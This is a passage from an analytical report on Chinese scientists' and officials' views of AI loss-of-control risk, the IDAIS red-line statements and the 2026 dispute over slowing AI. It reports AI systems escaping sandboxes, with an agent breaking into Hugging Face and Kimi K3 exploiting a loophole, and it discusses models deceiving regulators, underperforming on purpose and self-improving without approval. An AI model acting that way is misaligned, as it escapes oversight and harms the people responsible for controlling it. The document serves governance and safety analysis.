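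In late April 2026, Xue Lan and Zeng spoke on a panel about existential risk that the American senator Bernie Sanders convened in Washington. All four speakers considered uncontrollable AI a plausible outcome, according to *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), an account by Xue's own Institute for AI International Governance. In his answers to Sanders, which the institute published as *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue blamed the weakness of international efforts on uncertainty about the risks, the speed of the technology and geopolitics. He proposed that China and the United States work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols, but did not call for a halt.

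At the same panel, Zeng said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence from bringing catastrophic risk. In an earlier interview with People's Daily, excerpted that February in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he had concluded from this that it was "better to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster. He contrasted superintelligence with privacy leaks and disinformation, which he said developers could deal with by repeatedly attacking, defending and evaluating their models. He also said that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent the reckless development of superintelligence while there were no rules.

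This is milder than the pause he had endorsed three years earlier. In the published excerpts, Zeng did not say how long the slowdown should last or at what level of capability it should begin. He did insist that developers should not lower safety guardrails, even if the guardrails might make a model less capable. A company that followed this advice would give up some performance that a competitor might keep.

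### Why would superintelligence protect people?

Zeng's most distinctive argument concerns motives. He told the Security Council that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding such reasons might take decades. The argument, as he has developed it in later interviews and lectures, has four premises:

1. Superintelligence will surpass people in every respect and have a mind of its own, so people will struggle to understand or control it.
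2. If people cannot force it to protect them, it will do so only for reasons of its own.
3. Nobody has yet given it such reasons.
4. Power alone does not supply them, as the way people treat weaker species shows.

If all four are true, anyone who builds superintelligence now is relying on its goodwill with no reason to expect it. Zeng has said that superintelligence might turn out "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent", and that the uncertainty itself is the cause for concern.

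Zeng usually illustrates the fourth premise with ants. In a 2024 interview that MIRI quotes, he said of superintelligence that "it will see humans as humans see ants". In a lecture described in Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, he observed that generative AI models, when asked about ants, tend to list ways for humans to use them, such as in medicine, in jam or as animal feed. He blamed human habits of thought for these answers, and asked whether people who fear harm from superintelligence had ever considered protecting ants. On this account, people are partly the source of the danger, since a system that learns from human writing may also learn that the strong are entitled to use the weak.

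The best objection is to the first premise. An aircraft's autopilot needs no reason of its own to keep the passengers alive, because engineers have designed it to fly safely. Zeng himself told the Security Council that there is no "I" in today's AI models. If engineers can build more powerful systems that also lack a self, they need to design those systems well rather than persuade them.

Zeng replies that superintelligence would no longer be a tool. In the People's Daily interview, he described it as a "life-like entity" that would develop autonomous consciousness. Whether this is true depends partly on how superintelligence is defined. The Future of Life Institute defines it only by performance, as AI that can outdo all humans at most cognitive tasks, and a system could meet that standard without being conscious. Zeng gave no evidence in the interview that great ability would produce autonomous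 consciousness.

But his second reply does not depend on consciousness. He argued that if a superintelligent system's goals differ even slightly from human values, its great abilities could make the difference catastrophic. A system with no self could also cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly specified goal very effectively. On this view, people lack a reliable way to give a powerful system the right goals, which is close to Yao's complaint about missing guarantees.

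Developers usually teach models human values by having people rate the models' answers, then training the models on those ratings. Zeng expects this method to fail with superintelligence. He would prefer AI to develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism, so that it protects people because it cares about them. His slides for *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* compare such an AI to the virtuous person of Confucian, Taoist and Buddhist thought.

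Zhang Bo's warnings raise a serious problem for this plan. He expects "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a "subjective consciousness". He has also speculated that aligning a language model fully with humans would require giving it self-awareness, and considers this unnecessary because machine intelligence need not resemble the human kind. Engineers who want a machine to care about people for its own reasons may therefore have to give it the independent will that makes it dangerous. Zeng can answer that self-awareness may emerge anyway, and that it would then be better to shape it early. The plan is a reasonable precaution if consciousness is likely, but an unwise risk if engineers could avoid it.

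Another difficulty is that people have empathy and moral intuition but still pay little attention to ants. Cai, a Chinese scientist who signed the pause letter, told the South China Morning Post that people cannot simply pray for AI to keep its compassion for humans as it grows smarter. Rather like Zeng, Cai hoped that people could still coach it to be good.

Zeng accepts that people would have to change as well. He told the Security Council that his team's preliminary research suggested humans might need to treat each other, other species and the environment differently. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call their approach "co-alignment" because humans and AI are to align with each other. Kinder behaviour might give future systems a better example to learn from, but it would not oblige them to follow it. The change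 would also require the cooperation of all humanity, as Zeng told the Council, and developers could build superintelligence long before that happens. His argument therefore supports delaying superintelligence more than it supports the remedy he proposes.

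## Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). These statements are better evidence of what scientists from both sides can agree on than the open letters, which Chinese scientists signed but did not write. Participants have produced five statements since 2023, which describe in far more detail than the letters what developers and governments should do.

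### How the dialogues work

Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio convened the first meeting in October 2023. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who has also won the Turing Award. More than 20 scientists and governance experts from China, North America and Europe met for three days at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Only some of them signed the resulting statement, according to Tsinghua AIR, the research institute that Zhang founded.

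The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit set up by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, supports the series. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Local partners help to host the meetings, including BAAI in Beijing in March 2024 and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute in July 2025. State-backed Chinese laboratories have therefore co-hosted two of the five meetings.

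Participants discuss research and policy, agree on a text and often present it to more powerful people. In Beijing they spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account. The organisers publish only the final statement and a short summary of each meeting, so outsiders cannot tell which proposals failed or who opposed them.

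### Oxford, Beijing and Venice

The Oxford signatories wanted governments to know who has powerful AI, so they proposed that anyone creating, selling or using a model above a certain capability threshold, including an open-source copy, should have to register it. Independent auditors would examine frontier developers' security and the safety of their models. Developers would also give the authorities predictions of their systems' behaviour, which officials could later compare with what happened. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, gives the full text in both languages.

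The signatories called on leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They asked governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

The signatories' most drastic demand was that operators immediately shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with every copy, though they had not yet defined the red lines. Nobody can shut down every copy of a model with open weights, because some may be running on computers the developer does not know about. The signatories wanted governments to cooperate on preserving the ability to shut systems down, but did not explain how that would work for open-weight models.

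The Chinese version is slightly stronger than the English one, so the warning was evidently not toned down for Chinese readers. In English, AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while in Chinese it "will" (*jiang*). In the English text, developers would demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that a system will not cross the red lines, while in the Chinese text they would do so to obtain the regulators' approval.

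Five months later, the Beijing meeting defined the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five, and the signatories expected to add more:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system must not be capable of copying or upgrading itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
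- **Power seeking.** No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously if they cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
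- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross the other four lines.

The other limits depend on the last one, because regulators cannot enforce a limit if the system can hide that it has crossed it. "Unduly" is the vaguest word in the list. An AI agent that runs a business will gain some influence for its owner, and the signatories did not say how much influence would be undue.

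The signatories said developers should have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. They also proposed that countries have access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard. The signatories included Zhang Peng of Z.ai and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Both companies would have to prove that their systems met the requirement, but neither man promised this on his employer's behalf.

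IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting that September, describes what such proof might look like. Its "Safety Assurance Framework" has two levels of scrutiny. Governments would set early-warning thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model might be approaching a red line. Developers would need to do only limited testing on models below these thresholds, but for models above them they would have to submit a *safety case*, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe, as engineers in other safety-critical fields already do.

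The Venice signatories wanted a safety case because they considered testing too crude to guarantee safety. They also wanted monitoring after release, including automatic checks that would shut a model down if someone ran it in conditions its safety case did not cover. They wrote that states "should" require regular tests and outside audits, but only that states "could" require independent experts to approve the safety case "prior to further training or deployment". Required approval before further training would be the strongest kind of norm, because a refusal would stop a developer from building a more capable system.

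The participants called safety a global public good, meaning that every country benefits when one of them prevents a catastrophe. They therefore asked states to cooperate on safety research and keep it separate from their competition over capabilities. They also wanted research into ways for states to check each other's claims.

The Venice statement exists in two versions. In the one Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, new global research funds would eventually reach a third of AI research and development. The archived version has only "a significant fraction". The precise figure in the Oxford and Beijing statements may have become harder to agree on.

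### Testing one red line

The ban on self-improvement is a red line that would need much more work to become an enforceable rule. For example, a regulator would need a way to tell whether a new model had crossed it.

The Beijing text is ambiguous. Read strictly, it requires both human approval and human assistance, so a company that approved a fully automated research programme and then left the AI to run it would break the rule. On a looser reading, the company's approval would be enough. The signatories also did not specify how large an improvement must be to count. They were probably not worried about a model that writes slightly faster code for its own training, although that is self-improvement in a sense.

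If the regulator settles these points, engineers can test whether the model can improve itself without assistance. They give it a copy of its own weights, its training code and a fixed amount of computing power, on machines with no outside connection, and leave it to work without help. After a set period, they compare the new version with the old one on problems that neither has seen. The model passes the test for self-improvement if the new version is reliably better and repeated runs give the same result.

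The approval requirement needs a separate test. The engineers tell the model that it must ask permission before changing itself. They then refuse permission and watch whether it changes itself anyway or looks for a way around the refusal.

If a model improves itself in these tests, the regulator has strong evidence that it can do so. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with more computing power or better tools. It might also have performed badly on purpose, a possibility that motivates both the ban on deception and Yao's warnings.

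The Beijing signatories would also accept quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, but Yao finds that today's AI lacks them. A developer's safety case would therefore probably combine evidence that attempts at self-improvement failed with evidence of outside controls, such as locks on the model's weights and a record of who approved each training run. Such controls show that people can prevent the model from improving itself, but the Beijing text forbids the ability to do so, which the model might still have.

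Deciding who should evaluate the models is just as difficult. Developers know their models best but have the most to gain from a favourable result. Government regulators can demand access, but a rival country may not trust their conclusions. The Venice signatories proposed that third-party auditors have access to a developer's staff, systems and records, and that independent experts assess the most advanced models. They did not decide who would appoint these experts or whether any would be foreign.

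Some of the signatories regard the red lines as unfinished. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, records that Zhang Ya-Qin called for investment in research to define the red lines. According to Concordia AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has since included "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D" in its own risk framework.

### Deception and human control

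When the scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025, they began treating deception as a present danger. They wrote that some existing systems had already shown "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, saw greater urgency in this because the earlier statements had placed most of the risks in the future.

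The signatories said that developers of advanced models should have to evaluate and red-team them rigorously, and monitor them before and after release. They asked governments to agree on verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards. They also asked researchers to look for ways to make systems safe from the start, so that developers do not have to add safeguards to a finished model.

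The red lines had changed, however. The organisers describe those proposed in Shanghai as limits on "actions AI must never take", whereas three of the five Beijing lines had covered what a system is *able* to do. Under a limit on actions, developers could build a system capable of improving itself unaided as long as it never did so, but a limit on abilities would rule out building it at all. Limits on actions are easier to accept, and violations are easier to recognise. But if an AI system escapes human control, people may recognise the violation too late to correct it.

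Gu (2025) covered the meeting for the Chinese news site Huanqiu in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*. Gu wrote that the Beijing statement had urged the industry to put a "tightening band" on AI, a reference to the golden band that keeps the Monkey King obedient in the novel *Journey to the West*. Gu presented the Shanghai text as a step from preventing abuse of the technology to aligning and controlling general-purpose AI.

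### A legal compact on cyber and biological misuse

Nine months later, participants met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, mainly to discuss attacks that AI makes easier for people to carry out. Tsinghua University reports that they drafted and signed the statement at the meeting. The full text appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026).

The signatories predicted that within a year non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had previously had. They considered some damage likely whatever anyone did. They wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. AI systems had overtaken experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting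 experiments. By mid-2025 they could help untrained people with some steps of laboratory work.

For cyberattacks, the demands that would require restraint fit together as a procedure:

1. Governments and developers jointly set thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities.
2. A model that reaches a threshold has to undergo testing before release.
3. Developers delay wider availability where the results warrant it, while people assess the risks and repair weaknesses.
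4. Vetted defenders get early access so that they can fix their systems first.
5. For the most dangerous models, developers verify users' identities and restrict access.

The signatories wanted the thresholds and delays "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". This proposal goes well beyond the Chinese companies' promises of December 2024, which included testing but no delay. The signatories gave no figure for any threshold and did not say who would be party to the compact. It could be a treaty between states or a set of agreements between each government and its own companies. The Chinese text uses *falü qiyue* ("legal contract"), which does not make clear which was meant.

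Companies can already delay a release without a compact. Dong notes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that the American developer Anthropic gave only selected institutions access to its Mythos model in April 2026, and later opened it to the public with extra guardrails. That was the company's own decision. A compact would bind competitors to the same rule, so each would lose less by delaying.

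The signatories considered delay particularly important for open-weight models because releasing the weights is irreversible. They wanted developers of open models to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, a method known as *pre-training data filtering*. They acknowledged that this would slow but not stop the spread of dangerous capabilities. They also wanted to limit the most dangerous biological capabilities to vetted users until better defences exist.

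These demands would affect Chinese developers more than most American ones, because many of China's leading developers have built their reputations on open models. A company that keeps its weights private can release a model in stages, check who is using it and withdraw access. A company that publishes its weights can do none of this afterwards, so its main options before publication are to filter the training data, postpone the release or keep the model closed. The Chinese scientists who signed in London were therefore asking these developers to give up part of the advantage they had gained from open models.

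The two language versions differ. The English text ends with a warning about "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks like careless translation. The difference in how they define a non-state actor is more important. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI, while the Chinese covers those who act without government authorisation. A private hacking firm working for a state could fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one.

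### From loss of control to misuse

| Statement | Loss of control | Misuse by people | Strongest demand on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | A serious future risk | A near-term risk, including terrorism | Shut down every copy of a system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, 2024 | Self-improvement, power seeking, deception | Weapons and cyberattacks | Build no system that crosses the five red lines |
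| Venice, 2024 | A possible catastrophe | A possible catastrophe | Possibly, no further training without outside approval |
| Shanghai, 2025 | The main subject | A secondary subject | Provide safety assurance and respect global red lines |
| London, 2026 | One mention, in the closing paragraph | The main subject | Delay the release of models above a threshold |

The change of subject probably made agreement easier. The US and Chinese governments both want to keep cyberweapons away from terrorists and criminals, and they can say so without giving anything up. Loss of control is harder to agree on because the danger comes from systems that laboratories in both countries are trying to build.

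The Beijing red line on cyberattacks applied to any AI system, including a government's, and the Oxford signatories wanted operators to shut down systems that crossed it at once. The London signatories wrote that some frontier systems could now carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks, which comes close to describing systems over that line. However, the London statement does not mention red lines or shutdown. It calls for controls on who may use these systems and does not ask states to give up their own.

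The London procedure also starts too late to prevent uncontrolled self-improvement. Tests before release do not affect how a company uses a model internally, and the company could use an unreleased model to build its successor. The Oxford and Venice statements had covered the period before release by calling for proof of safety during training.

The scientists have not necessarily abandoned the subject. The Oxford signatories had already warned about terrorists, and each later meeting had its own theme, so the London meeting may have focused on the most urgent danger. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had supported a prohibition on superintelligence only six months earlier. Participants in London presented cyberattacks as a warning about wider risks, including loss of control, and some of their proposals would also help with those risks. A government that can test a model's hacking skills and delay its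 release has at least some of the staff and legal powers it would need to test for self-improvement.

The scientists' most detailed agreement so far is on the question where the two countries' interests differ least. They have not yet agreed on when a developer should stop training a model or who could order the developer to stop.

### Shared evidence and research priorities

Chinese scientists also contribute to two larger international projects that draw attention to the risk of losing control of AI without calling for a halt to its development. One is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and for which Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are senior advisers. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, and its advisory panel has nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations (International AI Safety Report, 2026). The report's survey of the evidence gives Chinese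 and Western scientists a common set of facts, but contributors do not commit to any particular response.

The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* (2025) reports that more than 100 experts from eleven countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for technical safety work. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), has Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin among its lead authors. It includes sections on assessing the risk of loss of control, audits, dangerous capabilities and the measurement of AI risk. A regulator would need better measurement to apply the red line on self-improvement.

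A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) aims to increase public and private investment so that safety research keeps pace with capabilities. Neither it nor Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law specifies what developers should do if safety research falls behind.

Researchers can agree on such priorities fairly easily because a method for detecting deception helps everyone who builds AI. *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance*, a statement by AIR Net, another international network, concerns the "unique responsibilities" of researchers. It is one of the few joint texts that scientists could act on without waiting for governments or companies.

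### A small group without power

Sceptics can object that the same few people keep signing the statements. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 106 signatures on the first four statements, from only 58 people, about 25 of whom work in China. Yao, Bengio and Russell signed all four. The organisers also choose whom to invite, so agreement among the guests is poor evidence of what most AI researchers think.

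About half of the 58 signatories signed only once, so the group is not closed. Few signatories come from industry. Besides Zhang Peng and Li Hang, they include a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun and a researcher at Anthropic. None of the four lists gives a current position at Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent, Google or OpenAI.

None of the signatories can bind a government. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said scientists' initiatives on military AI had yet to receive "significant attention or respect from governments", according to Xinhua (2025).

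In response, supporters of the dialogues such as Gardels compare them to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 and helped prepare the ground for several arms-control treaties. Those scientists had no power to bind governments either. Gardels argues that only "disinterested scientists" with inside knowledge of the technology have the moral weight to counter companies and security services. However, he co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, and some signatories run AI companies or sell safeguards, so they are not disinterested. The Pugwash scientists also succeeded only when governments wanted a treaty.

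The evidence from China itself is better. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It argues that prominent Chinese figures made safety a legitimate possible policy priority by taking part in international forums and statements, though it ranked below economic growth. An internationally connected group then helped create CnAISDA. Carnegie's examples of these forums and statements are the 2023 British summit and the one-sentence statement on extinction, so only part of the effect can be attributed to IDAIS.

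Some signatories hold posts that matter more than their signatures. Wei Kai, who signed in Shanghai, directs the AI institute at CAICT and chairs the AIIA's general working group. His colleague Hu Naying, who also signed, leads the alliance's work on security governance. They cannot make commitments for the ministry above them, but their institute tests Chinese models and collects the companies' safety commitments. If the thresholds proposed in London ever become part of Chinese testing, people in such posts will probably have to write them.

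## Chinese arguments against slowing AI development

Many Chinese officials, executives and researchers disagree with the scientists who signed these statements. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). People who hold this view seldom claim that AI is harmless, but they think that calls to slow its development exaggerate the danger or serve American interests, and that China would lose by heeding them.

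### The exchange of September 2026

The dispute came into the open in September 2026, after a summer of alarm in the United States. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the people building AI sincerely believed it could "kill us all" within a decade, as Thorbecke (2026) recounts in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

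On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing the growth of capabilities to allow time to manage the risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the idea. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), Amodei wanted the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit", and at minimum to rule out using AI to develop biological weapons.

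While asking China to cooperate on a slowdown, Amodei's essay also urged Washington to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China, and to act against *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a competitor's outputs. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted him as expecting these measures to "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years.

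Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The Chinese wording is less pointed. Wu and Cao (2026), in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, report that Guo said spreading "all kinds of threat narratives" serves nobody's interests. This could include claims that China is a threat, which Amodei's essay also made, although the Chinese headline mentions only the threat from AI.

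The commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. But President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, accused Amodei in an editorial of following a "Cold War playbook" to curb China's development, as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported. But the editorial also warned that excluding China from global innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control". The newspaper evidently considered loss of control possible, even though it attacked Amodei for warning about it.

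### Would a slowdown freeze the American lead?

A country that is ahead loses less from a freeze than one that is catching up. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Amodei's essay "an attempt to hang on to a vanishing market lead". Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert interviewed in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

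China's leaders and companies both have a lot at stake in AI. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said that Xi Jinping sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power.

The timing gives these critics some support. According to Qi, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a performance gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. A company with such a small lead has commercial reasons to want a pause, and Amodei said openly that he wanted the lead to grow.

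However, someone can want a lead and also sincerely fear loss of control. A laboratory that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety tests without being overtaken. This may be why Amodei combined a slowdown with chip controls. The combination still offers China very little, since American laboratories would gain their extra time by slowing Chinese ones. The critics are right to object to these terms, but the terms are not evidence of whether the danger is real.

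If the danger of runaway AI development is real, China cannot escape it by winning the race. Hengesbaugh argues in *Thought for the week* that such development does not serve China's interests. Zheng Nanning made a related point to a Chinese audience in 2025, warning about hasty deployment.

Ma's prediction is harder to assess. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, at some commercial cost, but this delayed a product and not the research behind it.

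### Can competitors give credible warnings?

Several Chinese experts are more skeptical of who is making the case for slowing AI development than of the case itself. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on technology policy, found it contradictory that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while advocating restrictions on China. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical machines) at an institute in Shenzhen, argued more generally that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Foreigners then have reason to treat its warnings as coming from a rival state.

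Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) describes how deep this distrust goes. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul that summer, she told a well-travelled Chinese attendee that Amodei wants democracies to dominate AI because he believes in democracy. The man was baffled that this was the whole explanation. Zhang writes that political analysts in Beijing study balance sheets and opinion polls to explain American behaviour, and expect to find a coordinated plot against China. She thinks their methods are sound but often miss how sincerely Americans hold their beliefs and how much Americans quarrel with each other.

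In *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, the commentator Zhou Zhou (2026) presents the American debate as a struggle over who may define danger and write the rules. Zhou suspects every side, including the hardware companies that dismiss the risks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the call for a slowdown, which would reduce demand for his company's chips.

A reader can distrust Anthropic and still believe the warning about loss of control. A motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not prove the claim false. Some people who gain nothing from American market share also share this concern. Yao and Zeng Yi have warned of catastrophe for years, and Xue Lan, who agrees with them, belongs to the same Tsinghua institute as Xiao Qian.

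### Falling behind as a danger

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, fears that one American company will stay ahead in AI for good. In a blog post that spread widely in September, he described two extremes that society might move towards. In one, which he called communism, AI greatly improves everyone's standard of living. In the other, which he named after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few companies keep the best AI and most of the resources for themselves. He thought permanent control by Anthropic would lead to the second, and compared it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

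Irene Zhang calls this comparison abhorrent, but found that readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported Liu. Liu sees cheap, open models as protection against a monopoly and says this is why he stays at DeepSeek.

The danger he describes is real, and safety tests would do little to prevent it. But open release also spreads dangerous capabilities, as the scientists who met in London warned.

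Liu's account of his own work also weakens the case for racing. He specialises in kernels, the programs that run a model's calculations efficiently on chips, and expects AI to match him within a year. He carries on because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped, a situation he calls a "cruel arms race". This gives him a reason to want everyone to stop at once.

Asked about American calls for a slowdown, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they feel the risks too (Reuters, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, 2026). He reasoned that American companies have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, so they may perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot.

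Xu also called for a balance between development and risk. IT Home, a Chinese technology site that covered the transcript Huawei published in October, reported that he thought Chinese developers might then come to feel as the American companies do. In making this argument, he accepted that the American warnings might be correct.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese models trail American ones by only 2.7 per cent, because developers of nearly level models should face nearly the same risks. Both claims can be true only if American laboratories have much stronger unreleased models, which is roughly what Xu suspects.

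Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab agrees that staff at American laboratories may see more dangerous things than their Chinese counterparts do (Stan 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). But Qian has also argued that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms.

Chinese developers appear to be encountering some of these risks already. Thorbecke reports that Frontier Security, an American company, found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had exploited a loophole in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-authored by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy".

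Even if Xu is right about the gap, learning that a system is dangerous by building it risks serious harm, and the worst accidents might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. American laboratories could instead share what they have seen, and Thorbecke proposes direct channels between companies and researchers for this purpose. Some readers may discount Amodei's essay because of his commercial interests, but Huawei has commercial interests too, as China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment needed to train advanced AI.

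### How CAICT ranks loss of control

The most systematic case for treating loss of control as a distant problem is in a 58-page report on AI safety that CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published in November 2025. According to ChinAI, its four authors work for CAICT, the AIIA, the industry ministry and the police ministry. They discuss models that resist alignment or develop self-awareness, but they want the government to deal with other risks first.

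The authors rank risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarises the results:

| Priority | Risks | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Serious risks that current systems already show; the authors give no examples | High severity and likelihood |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbot services in certain industries | Relatively low severity, but high likelihood and mature technology |
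| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control linked to AGI | Very high severity, but low near-term likelihood and immature technology |
| Low | For example, applications still at the proof-of-concept stage | Early technology or limited reach |

CAICT thus ranks a leak of customer data above the loss of human control over AGI. This ranking has some justification, since regulators have limited staff and cannot easily write rules for a system that nobody has built. CAICT does not dismiss the danger, and it also recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

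But a very severe harm can deserve high priority even when it is unlikely. Suppose a data leak has a 90 per cent chance of happening in a given year and would do one unit of harm, while loss of control has a one in a thousand chance and would do 100,000 units. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives an expected harm of 0.9 for the leak and 100 for loss of control. These numbers are invented, but the expected harm from loss of control would have to be more than a hundred times smaller to reverse the order. CAICT's method also comes close to counting one fact twice, because AGI's immaturity is the main reason harm from it is unlikely soon.

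Waiting makes sense if clear warning signs will appear before the danger does and the government can then prepare quickly. Chinese scientists have cast doubt on both. Yao expects deception, which could hide the warning signs, and Zeng thinks finding a remedy might take decades.

CAICT's monitoring may also have narrowed. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". According to ChinAI, an update in May 2025 reported only on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

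Under CAICT's method, loss of control should move up the ranking as the technology matures, and two later documents would give CAICT grounds to raise it if it repeated the exercise. Two senior CAICT staff had already signed the first, the Shanghai statement of July 2025, which treated deception by AI systems as a present danger. The second, the September 2026 third edition of TC260's safety framework, warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and called for vigilance about whether it could exceed human control.

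### An off switch and a Western fear

Confidence that AI can be governed also rests on confidence in the Chinese state. Lily Kuo wrote in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Straits Times, that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by simply cutting the power, blacking out the internet and rounding up the people responsible. In *NYT* (2026), a Russian summary of the article, Mamaev adds that the authorities showed during the pandemic that they could quarantine whole cities. The government also has less drastic tools, including security assessments and a mandatory standard for AI agents that it is drafting, according to Reuters.

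An off switch works only if officials know they need it and can reach the system. A deceptive model could keep them from knowing, and they could not reach copies of an open model on servers abroad.

Some experts at Chinese state institutions want the government to have stronger powers over AI. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. He argues that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, and that the State Council should have explicit legal authority to suspend the development or use of particular high-risk technologies. He acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether China needs a comprehensive AI law, according to AI Safety in China.

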